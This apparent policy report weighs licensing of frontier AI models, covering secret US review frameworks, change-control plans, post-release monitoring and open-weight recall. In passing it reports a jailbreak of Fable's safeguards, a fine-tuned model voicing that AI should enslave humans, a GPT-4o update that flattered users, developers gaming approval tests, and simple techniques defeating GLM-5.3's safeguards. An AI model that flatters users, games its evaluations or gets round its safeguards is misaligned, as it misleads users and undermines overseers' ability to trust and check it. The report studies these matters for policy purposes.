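| Reason | A jailbreak of its safeguards | None specific to Mythos | Unspecified security concerns |
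| Public evidence | Anthropic's account of the Amazon report | None specific to Mythos | OpenAI's own test results |
| Known changes | A filter for the reported jailbreak | None described | "Many changes", not described |

### The unpublished framework

The order's voluntary framework was supposed to replace this improvisation with a procedure. A White House official said on 3 August that agencies had finished the framework by the deadline, but wouldn't say what was in it. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone.

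The next day, White House staff briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but according to Semafor, neither they nor Meta had seen details of the framework itself before the briefing. This suggests that the administration did not show the three companies how it had handled their comments.

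The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, listed the details of the White House framework for testing AI models that would stay hidden, including the evaluation criteria, the companies covered and the partners with early access. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

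CAISI's findings might have filled some of the gap, but officials had told it to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked staff at the centre, by then renamed, to report informally to a White House office. Both changes make it harder for outsiders to tell a technical judgement from a political one.

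Semafor expected the framework to follow the evaluations already under way, so the handling of GPT-5.6 may be the best available guide to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the rules are not public, a launch without visible delay could mean that the government reviewed the model quickly, that it reviewed the model earlier and in private, or that the model was below the threshold.

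### Auditors by 31 December

In the autumn the White House turned from individual releases to the companies' internal controls. After a meeting with Trump in late September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

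The pledges had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed that by 31 December each would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

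The White House set these dates with the companies but has no legal means of enforcing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release two models in the spring and receive its first audit in the summer without breaking its promise.

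The accord could still matter, because outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed, and a public promise is awkward to break. But the companies will choose their auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. No release depends on what the auditors conclude, so the December deadlines resemble licensing less than the June episodes did.

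### The dispute over whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument from the left. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that the steps work together to make the framework "voluntary" in name only. In its view, the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and its treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens any company that refuses.

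The Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, reached nearly the same conclusion and called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It considers this worse in some ways than open licensing, where an agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and companies can challenge its reasons. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, also describes an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one.

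After Axios reported that the government had approved GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited preview at the government's request.

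The official was right that no known rule required OpenAI to wait, but overstated what the order does. The order's disclaimer limits what Section 3 authorises and would not stop the Commerce Department from issuing another export-control order.

Strictly, neither case was pre-market licensing. Fable's withdrawal was compulsory, but it came after release, which makes it closer to a recall. The government asked for the restriction on GPT-5.6 before release, but did not require it. The critics' argument depends on the claim that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

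That link is plausible. OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best public model was offline. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI explained that cooperating was the best path to a wider release, which suggests it did not feel free to launch when it liked. But it also wanted to influence the framework, and it may have shared some of the security concerns. Determining whether it acted out of fear or willingness to cooperate would require seeing what happened to a developer that declined such a request and released its model anyway.

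Cato goes further, arguing that companies that do not submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. Fable is poor evidence for this because Anthropic had let the government test it. If anything, the case shows that cooperating before launch does not protect a company afterwards, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

For GPT-5.6, "licensing in practice" is still the better description. The government tested the model, limited who could have it and then allowed its release, and OpenAI waited for each step. The company faced the delay of a licence without any of the protections, such as a known standard, a deadline, written reasons or a right of appeal. That is why the Center for American Progress and Cato both want Congress to pass a statute, though they disagree about AI regulation in general. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict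 models, subject to disclosure and court review, while Cato wants narrow criteria limited to significant risks. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, which the MONITOR Act would create.

### What the delays can test

The episode answers one practical question about licensing by showing that the US government can stop a frontier model, and do so very quickly. The order against Fable and Mythos came three days after their launch and left both services without users within hours. Reversing it took 18 days. CAISI also examined Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6 in overlapping weeks, which is mildly encouraging evidence that a small government body could keep up, although nobody outside can judge how thorough it was.

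This power has limits that were not apparent in June. Both companies host their models, so they could switch off or restrict access, but a similar order could not have recalled downloaded weights. The ban also had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says could reproduce the demonstration that led to it. And both companies have large businesses in the US and reason to stay on good terms with its government, which may not be true of every future developer.

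These cases don't show whether a published standard would work. Outsiders know only the decisions, and to judge a standard they would also need to know what it required and how each model scored. They cannot tell whether the reviews held back safe models or let through dangerous ones, or whether developers who knew the standard in advance would test more or learn to game the test. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's argument for a strict standard depends on the regulator committing to it beforehand, and nobody did that in June.

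Declassifying the threshold would help less than it seems to, because the order uses it to determine which models the framework covers. The order sets no score that a model must reach to be released. The government acted against Fable on a report about a jailbreak and did not cite a score on the benchmark as justification.

Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models on published test questions and a detailed hacking benchmark might help attackers. But a regulator can hide the questions and still publish the pass mark. China does roughly this, publishing its list of 31 risks and its 90% pass mark while officials keep their own tests secret.

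The closest thing to a public standard to come out of the episode is a draft that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Fable's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same things and the technique was narrow. It might score high on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Whether such a jailbreak justified taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people would then depend on how the four scores are combined, which the draft does not yet specify.

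## Updates, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

CAISI examined Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic added a new filter. Developers adjust hosted models constantly, so no regulator could do that for every change, and most changes make little difference to safety. A licensing law therefore has to specify which changes reopen an approval.

### Changes that could reopen an approval

An approval rests on test results, and a change matters to the extent that it puts those results out of date.

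| Change | Results it puts out of date | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Nearly all of them | Repeat the tests, with a new approval for a new base model |
| New tools | Dangerous capability and misbehaviour | New approval if the model can now spend money, run code or operate other systems |
| More computing at run time | Dangerous capability | Retest at the highest setting on offer |
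| Looser safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards | New approval, after fresh attacks |
| New group of users | Exposure and benefit | New approval if the group is more vulnerable, such as children |

Increases in run-time computing are easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and pick the best attempt. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model at two computing settings. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. An approval should therefore state the most computing that the testers used, especially as customers will be able to afford more when chips get cheaper.

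A developer should be free to tighten a safeguard such as a filter at once, since waiting would leave a known weakness in place, but should need permission to loosen one. Bills that only require disclosure are weaker on this point. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the June 2026 forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, under which large developers would have to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days. A developer could apparently relax its rules before telling the public.

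Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models, developers carry out a full risk assessment before release and again before a significant update, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they also run lighter tests at set points in between. Developers report the results to the regulator but do not wait for its approval.

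"Significant" is as hard to define here as "substantial modification" was in the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could avoid some of the argument over the definition by having developers run a fixed set of tests on every version, and reopening the approval whenever a result worsened by more than a set margin. A developer would need about 43,000 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.2%, which is affordable if software grades the answers. As with uplift, the baseline should stay fixed, so developers should compare each update with the approved version as well as the previous one.

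### The FDA's change control plans

Makers of medical devices that contain AI have a way to get future changes approved in advance. They can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, they can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the current guidance, from August 2025. In a webinar on the previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), officials explained the three parts of a plan:

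1. A description of each planned change, including the performance it should reach and whether software will make the change automatically.
2. A protocol for making and checking each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, compared with the unmodified device.

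The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a few, each specific enough to test. If a change isn't in the plan, or the updated device doesn't reach a pass mark, the maker usually has to file a new application.

The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. If retraining makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, the maker can release the update. If the maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover this change and the change could affect safety.

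Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in any subgroup. Fibresolve is a good candidate for a plan because its sensitivity and specificity cover most of what a doctor needs to know about whether it still works.

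EU law has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed that description must be.

### A change plan for Alder

For Alder, a plan might permit these changes:

| Planned change | Condition for releasing it without a new application |
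|---|---|
| Retrain the weights on new coding examples | Hazard scores stay within two points of the approved version's, and Alder cheats no more often |
| Relax a filter that blocks harmless requests | Paid attackers need at least as long to get past it as before |
| Add a language | Rates of harmful errors and wrong refusals match those in English |
| Double the run-time computing | Hazard scores at the new maximum stay below the licence's limits |

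The developer would always need a new application to change the base model, give it access to payment systems, offer accounts to children or publish the weights. The FDA's most important restriction is that the device must keep its intended use. That restriction has no equivalent for Alder, so the limits on hazards have to take its place.

The filter and the language are reasonable candidates because testers know roughly where to look for trouble. Retraining is much riskier. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious or extreme answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. Before that experiment, hardly anyone planning a coding update would have thought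 to test the model's views on humans.

Betley's training data were deliberately bad, but ordinary updates go wrong too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The update had done well on standard tests and people in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company concluded that several changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, may have caused the problem in combination. The FDA expects a plan to assess the combined effects of changes, but for a large model these can only be found by building the combined version and testing it, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery.

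A developer can also pass a planned test by luck. If it trains 20 unacceptable candidates for an update and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The regulator should therefore require developers to report every attempt, and should keep some test questions secret from them.

A plan could save paperwork for changes to the weights, but very little testing. It would work better for changes to the surrounding product, though it would bind only the licence holder. A customer that connected Alder to its payment system would need its own approval, or a contract with the developer that ruled this out.

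### Conditional approval and its record

When tests cannot settle a question before release, a regulator can approve a product on condition that the company settles it afterwards. The FDA has done this since 1992 through accelerated approval of drugs for serious diseases. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

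*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access added 76,164 years of life among about 179,000 older Americans who received cancer drugs for 90 uses with accelerated approval. Three of the approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain. But only 45% of the patients took a drug for a use in which it had been shown to extend life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval.

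The bargain depends on companies doing the follow-up work, and many are slow to do it. For drugs approved in 2008, the study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments after five years and had submitted another eight for review. Newer figures for the studies that the FDA requires by law are not much better. The FDA set 316 such requirements in the 2018 fiscal year, according to its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. By September 2024 companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) and were behind schedule on 75, and the FDA had released them from another 64, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Companies had done better on studies they had agreed to without a legal requirement, fulfilling 69 of 100 from the same year, perhaps because those studies were easier.

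*FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's more positive summary. The summary is accurate, since 70% of the open requirements were on schedule, but more than half of those were for studies that had not started and were not yet due to start.

Drug companies have been similarly slow to meet other post-approval requirements. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that companies finished fewer than a quarter of required studies in children by the original due date, and fewer than 60% within ten years of approval. In Canada, 25 drugs with conditional approval had gone at least four years without their conditions being met by May 2022, according to *Lessons from Canada’s notice of compliance with conditions policy*.

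Unfavourable results also seem to arrive later than favourable ones. In the paediatric study, labels took six years to gain an approval for children but eight to record that a drug was unsafe or did not work in them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 for the others. This may be partly because a large effect shows up sooner, but a company also has little reason to hurry a trial that could take its product off the market.

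*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 American approvals that ended in withdrawal, which took five years on average. Most AI models will have been replaced long before then, so similar delays would make conditional approval nearly useless for AI. A conditional licence for a model should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the required results, so that delay hurts the developer. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator could likewise require that monitoring be running before anyone uses the model.

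Follow-up after approval should be much easier for AI developers than for drug companies. They do not have to recruit patients or wait years for tumours to grow, and a million users can generate more data in a week than most trials collect. A regulator can also cap the number of users until the results arrive, as in a staged release.

### What monitoring would collect

Drug regulators hear about side effects from doctors, patients and companies, but often do not know exactly how many people took the drug. The developer of a hosted model can count every request but rarely learns what the user did with the answer. For Alder, a monthly report to the regulator might include:

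- the number of users and the kinds of task they brought
- blocked requests, suspended accounts and newly discovered jailbreaks
- harmful or unauthorised actions in a sample of Alder's work as an agent
- complaints and incidents, including those from companies that build on Alder
- the original approval tests, repeated on the live service

Repeating the tests would reveal changes that the developer had not declared or noticed. The FDA has a related concern about medical AI. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring for "data drift", which happens when the patients or images a device is used on start to differ from those it was developed on.

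The most informative records are also the most private, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A government that could search those conversations would have a powerful means of surveillance, and people might stop asking for help they need. Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to keep no record of their requests. Even keeping records is contentious. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI fought a court order to preserve chats that users had deleted.

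Developers can report patterns of use without handing over conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Analysts could learn from it that many people ask about insulin doses. But the minimum size that protects individuals can also hide a lone attacker, so the developer still needs identifiable records to investigate misuse. A reasonable compromise would give the regulator totals by default, and individual records only with a court's permission.

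Even with complete logs, it would often be unclear whether a model had caused a harm. Doctors traced limb defects to thalidomide partly because such defects were otherwise very rare. Many harms from chatbots would be extra cases of something already common, such as fraud or suicide. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 108,000 of a service's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect on anyone. An update that raised the rate by 1% would cause more than 1,000 additional deaths a year, and case reports alone would almost certainly not reveal them.

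A developer could look for such effects by giving an update to a random half of its users. With 600 million people in each half, each group would have about 13,500 suicides in three months, and the two totals could easily differ by 300 by chance. A 1% effect would be 135 deaths, too few to detect. The comparison would also require matching chatbot accounts to death records, which few people would accept. Random release is still useful for measuring more frequent outcomes that the developer can see, such as how often an agent deletes the wrong file.

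When a product contains several companies' software, investigators also have to work out which part failed. The AI Now Institute expects this to be difficult with AI, along with establishing liability and proving causation. Police who find malware on a victim's computer may have no way to tell which model helped to write it. If a suspect used a hosted model, they can at least ask the developer for records, but a suspect who used a downloaded model may not have kept any.

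### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling open weights

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has less power over a product once it is on sale, and has used that power less successfully. Hosted models should be easier to withdraw than medicines, because the developer can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable. The developer can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

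Users may still object to losing a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A hospital that relied on Alder to summarise discharge notes would have a more serious objection to a sudden shutdown. A licence could therefore require the developer to keep an earlier approved version ready to take over.

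The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

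Developers cannot keep such a switch for weights that other people have downloaded. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A regulator could order cloud companies to stop running a dangerous open-weight model, which would cut off many ordinary users but do little to stop an attacker with a private copy. The security rules in the EU's Code of Practice reflect this limit. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers must protect a model only until they release it publicly or retire it.

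This changes how much evidence a regulator needs before release. Under the earlier rule, approval makes sense if q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is below B / (B + H). Suppose a dangerous hosted model would do harm for one month before the developer withdrew it, and that this harm, H, is 100 times B, the benefit of a safe model. The regulator can then approve the model if q is below 1 in 101. If the weights were public, the harm might continue for three years, making H 36 times as large. A safe open-weight model would also be useful for longer, so let B triple. The condition becomes

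q < 3 / (3 + 3,600) ≈ 1 in 1,200

which is about twelve times as strict. A test that catches nine dangerous models in ten reduces q by a factor of about ten, so the open-weight release would need slightly more than one extra test of that quality, provided it was independent of the others. The gap would narrow for a disaster that happened in the first month, because withdrawal would come too late for the hosted model as well.

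The tests must also cover what other people could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. They judged that even this version was less capable than OpenAI's o3 and added only slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. This is the right kind of evidence, although attackers will have years to improve on the researchers' methods. For Alder, the regulator could treat publication of the weights as a separate application and consider it only after the model had spent several months as a hosted service. The developer could then submit records of real use, and the regulator could still refuse while refusing would limit who had the weights.

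## Effects on the speed of deployment

Keeping Alder's weights private for several months would also postpone any good that people could do with them. Licensing causes delay in three ways. Developers need time to prepare their evidence, and then they wait while the regulator works through the applications. Some companies never start a project because they expect these two delays, and this third effect does not appear in any record.

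Preparing the evidence is the slowest part of getting a medicine approved. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, describes more than a decade of research and development followed by a review that averages more than a year. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's view that the main burden of approval regulation comes from the experiments rather than the decision. The regulator isn't responsible for the whole decade, since a company would want to know whether its drug worked even if nobody required proof.

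AI developers can prepare most of their evidence much faster, because they can run millions of prompts in days and start while the model is still training. Only studies of people, such as uplift trials in a laboratory, take months. Time spent waiting for the regulator would therefore matter relatively more for AI, especially if the regulator had too few testers. In 2026, US government reviews kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 13, although the government had only two companies to deal with.

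### The drugs that nobody developed

The best-known estimate of projects never started comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. He used data from before the law to relate the number of new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) to the size of the drug market. From that relationship he projected about 40 new entities a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. To look for the law's benefits, he checked whether doctors before 1962 had tried new drugs and then abandoned them, and found little sign that useless drugs had been common. He calculated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

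Other economists and historians have found more possible reasons for the gap. Introductions had started to fall around 1960, before the law passed, and they fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation accounts for a factor of about two. Thalidomide had probably made companies more careful regardless of the law. Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), adds that reviewers were already asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, so comparing the years before and after 1962 does not cleanly isolate the law's effect.

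A count of new drugs also gives each one equal weight, although losing the tenth antihistamine matters much less than losing the first beta blocker. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but it doesn't explain the whole fall, and nobody knows how many of the missing drugs would have been important.

There is no comparable estimate for AI. China's lists of approved services, for example, leave out companies that never applied. Drug companies also have more protection from rivals during a review than AI developers do. A patent stops rivals from copying a drug while the FDA reviews it, and since 1984 American law has restored some of the patent time lost to testing and review. Nothing similar stops a rival from matching an AI model, so a long review could use up most of the period in which the developer can charge a high price. Investors who expect that may not pay for the training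 run.

### User fees and deadlines

A licensing agency can shorten its reviews, as the FDA did for new medicines. In the 1950s the FDA approved most of them within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008), but it slowed down as it added checks after disasters such as thalidomide. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the FDA promised faster decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

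The FDA's targets are now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. Average times have exceeded these targets, probably because they cover only one round of review and some drugs need more. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency expected to spend on new drug reviews that year. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to tell which did more to shorten the queues, but long queues were evidently avoidable.

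Faster decisions may have been worse. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline, and 3% of the others, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious on an American drug label.

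The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but he found that the FDA's own records were also missing some warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

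Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but most of the gap would disappear if five of the 13 belonged in the other group. The two sides also seem to disagree about which approvals came close to a deadline. According to Fierce Pharma, an FDA official told an industry conference that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but the study classified only 28% of them that way.

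Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Their data on meetings of the FDA's outside advisers suggest that the last steps suffer most, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaner data and those explanations included, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both teams had a stake in the result.

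One alternative explanation is that doubtful drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline, in which case they would have caused more trouble even without a rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this problem by studying informal deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they had been spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A difficult application has no obvious reason to finish just before New Year, so this result makes it more likely that rushing itself does some harm.

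An AI regulator with 30 days would be under more pressure than an FDA reviewer with ten months. For Alder, officials would probably write the licence conditions last, such as which users and filters the licence covers. If the pattern in the drug data carries over, they would make the most mistakes in those conditions.

### When a review is worth its delay

Deadlines can still do more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, if they save enough time. The same comparison applies to having a review at all. A review is worth its delay when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefit lost per month times the months of delay:

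q × c × H > b × t

As before, q is the chance that the model is dangerous and H is the harm if a dangerous model is released. In addition, c is the share of dangerous models that the review catches, b is the benefit lost per month of delay, and t is the length of the delay in months. The table uses invented figures for Alder and measures both harm and benefit in months of Alder's benefit.

| | 30-day review | 12-month review |
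|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that Alder is dangerous (q) | 5% | 5% |
| Assumed share of dangerous models caught (c) | 60% | 90% |
| Assumed harm from a dangerous release (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm prevented (q × c × H) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Benefit lost (b × t) | 1 | 12 |

On these assumptions, the short review is clearly worthwhile, but the long one is worse than no review because its eleven extra months of checking prevent only 1.5 more units of harm.

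The answer depends heavily on H. The 30-day review breaks even when H is about 33, and the 12-month review when H is about 267. The 12-month review is better than the 30-day review only when H exceeds about 733. Somebody who mainly expects fraud and bad advice might choose a figure below 100, while somebody who expects a pandemic might choose one in the thousands. The earlier example of the approval rule set H at 1,000 times a year's benefit, and at that value the 12-month review is clearly better. The answer also depends on q. If only one model in 100 were dangerous and H were still 100, even the 30-day review would lose more benefit through delay than it prevented in harm.

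The rule leaves out safe models that the regulator wrongly refuses, and these refusals would count against both reviews. It also treats b as fixed, although b depends on what people can use in the meantime.

Frontier models do not stay ahead for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares index scores showing that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed Fable 5 after 84 days. A 30-day review takes up more than a third of that time, and a 12-month review is over four times as long. Under a permanent 12-month review, new models would still arrive as often as before, but each would be a year late. The public would lose the difference between this year's models and last year's, so b should include only Alder's advantage over the model it would replace. That advantage could be most of the value of an early chatbot with no predecessor, but it might be quite small for a routine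 upgrade.

### Models that nobody has licensed

The calculation so far assumes that people keep using what they already have while they wait for Alder. They could also switch to an open-weight model that nobody has reviewed. Raschka measures how long they would have to wait for one by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

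The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open-weight models and found a gap of four to seven months, which had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

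If these gaps hold, a 30-day review of a closed model would finish before an open-weight model caught up with it. A 12-month review would finish about nine months after an open-weight model had caught up in general ability, and five or six months after one had caught up in hacking.

The availability of a similar model reduces both sides of the break-even rule. Users lose less by waiting if they can get something nearly as good, but the review also prevents less harm if attackers can get it too. The review could even cause harm by moving people from a hosted model with filters to one without them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work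 for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but most open-weight models share the weakness they describe.

Castro concludes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that American companies would bear the burden of compliance while determined attackers would get their models elsewhere.

 

That conclusion assumes that open-weight developers would keep their present pace if American models came out later, but some of them learn from those models and might slow down. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models and reproduce their abilities. Developers cannot do this with a model that is still under review, so delaying the American models would also delay their imitators somewhat, though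 nobody has measured by how much.

### Import and hosting rules

The Republican chairmen of the two committees published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. The main reasons were that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. These companies switched without facing any licensing delay, so a long delay would probably lead more companies to switch.

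Unlicensed models would be harder to keep out of a country than unapproved medicines. Companies can download them, so customs officers would have no shipment to inspect, and there may be no payment to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

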